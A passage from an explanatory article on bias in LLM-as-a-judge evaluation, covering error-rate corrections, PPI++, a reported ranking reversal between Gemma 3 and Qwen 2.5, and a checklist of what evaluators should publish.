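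Correcting the best model's results with the test's error rates would give a score of more than 150%. Chance can push a corrected score slightly above 100%, but one this high means that the test claims don't resemble the material being scored. The test claims were presumably much harder than typical ones, perhaps because the team deliberately included more doubtful claims.

Comparing two systems is even riskier, because the checker may judge one more accurately than the other. Suppose Report B relies on technical papers that the checker can't open, so the checker accepts only 65% of B's true claims instead of 90%. B's corrected score is then 0.40 / 0.45, or 89%, which puts it ahead of A. An evaluator who used the same error rates for both reports would wrongly rank A above B.

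Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. The model Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions by two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points (95% range 19 to 49). The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which means the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

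Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the range became too wide to be useful. Fiedler got a better result with PPI++, which starts from the accuracy of a human-labelled sample of each model's answers, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's scores on the sample and on the remaining answers. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was three times the true lead.

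A shared correction can mislead even when the difference in J could be due to chance. On mathematics questions, Mistral Large's J was 0.40 on Gemma's answers and 0.52 on Qwen's, and the 95% range for the difference included zero. The two models' true scores differed by only 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a range that excluded zero. When two systems are nearly tied, even a small bias in the checker can make one wrongly appear better.

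### What an evaluation should publish

Fiedler ends with a checklist of what researchers should report when they use LLM judges: whether and how they corrected the scores; the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J; and which kinds of uncertainty the ranges include. For research reports, readers also need to know what counted as a claim and what happened to claims that nobody could judge. The table shows what this could look like for Report A.

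| What to publish | Example for Report A |
|---|---|
| Claims checked | All 40, with conditions kept attached; no claims left out |
| Meaning of "accepted" | True according to the best evidence found, whether or not the report cites it |
| Checker | Name, version, instructions, search tools and date |
| Raw result | 32 accepted, 8 rejected, none marked "unknown" |
| Known-answer test | 50 true and 50 false claims rewritten from the report's own sentences, with a description of the planted errors |
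| Checker's error rates | Sensitivity 90% (79–96%), specificity 80% (67–89%), J = 0.7 |
| Corrected result | 86% (63–100%), allowing for the number of claims in both the report and the test |
| Serious errors | A separate list of false claims that affect the main conclusion |
| Records | Every claim with its verdict and evidence, the version of the labels and any later changes |

When comparing A with B, the evaluator should also give the checker's error rates for each report separately, and the difference in J with its 95% range. If that range excludes zero, the evaluator shouldn't apply the same correction to both. The evaluator should keep the known-answer claims private until the evaluation is over, since a developer who had seen them could tune a checker to pass.

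When J is low or differs between the reports, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing whichever method gives the most attractive result. If an evaluator had tested the checker on each of these two reports and found similar error rates, they could write that A is probably more accurate than B but that the size of the difference is very uncertain. Without a separate test for each report, they could say only that this checker accepted a larger share of A's claims.
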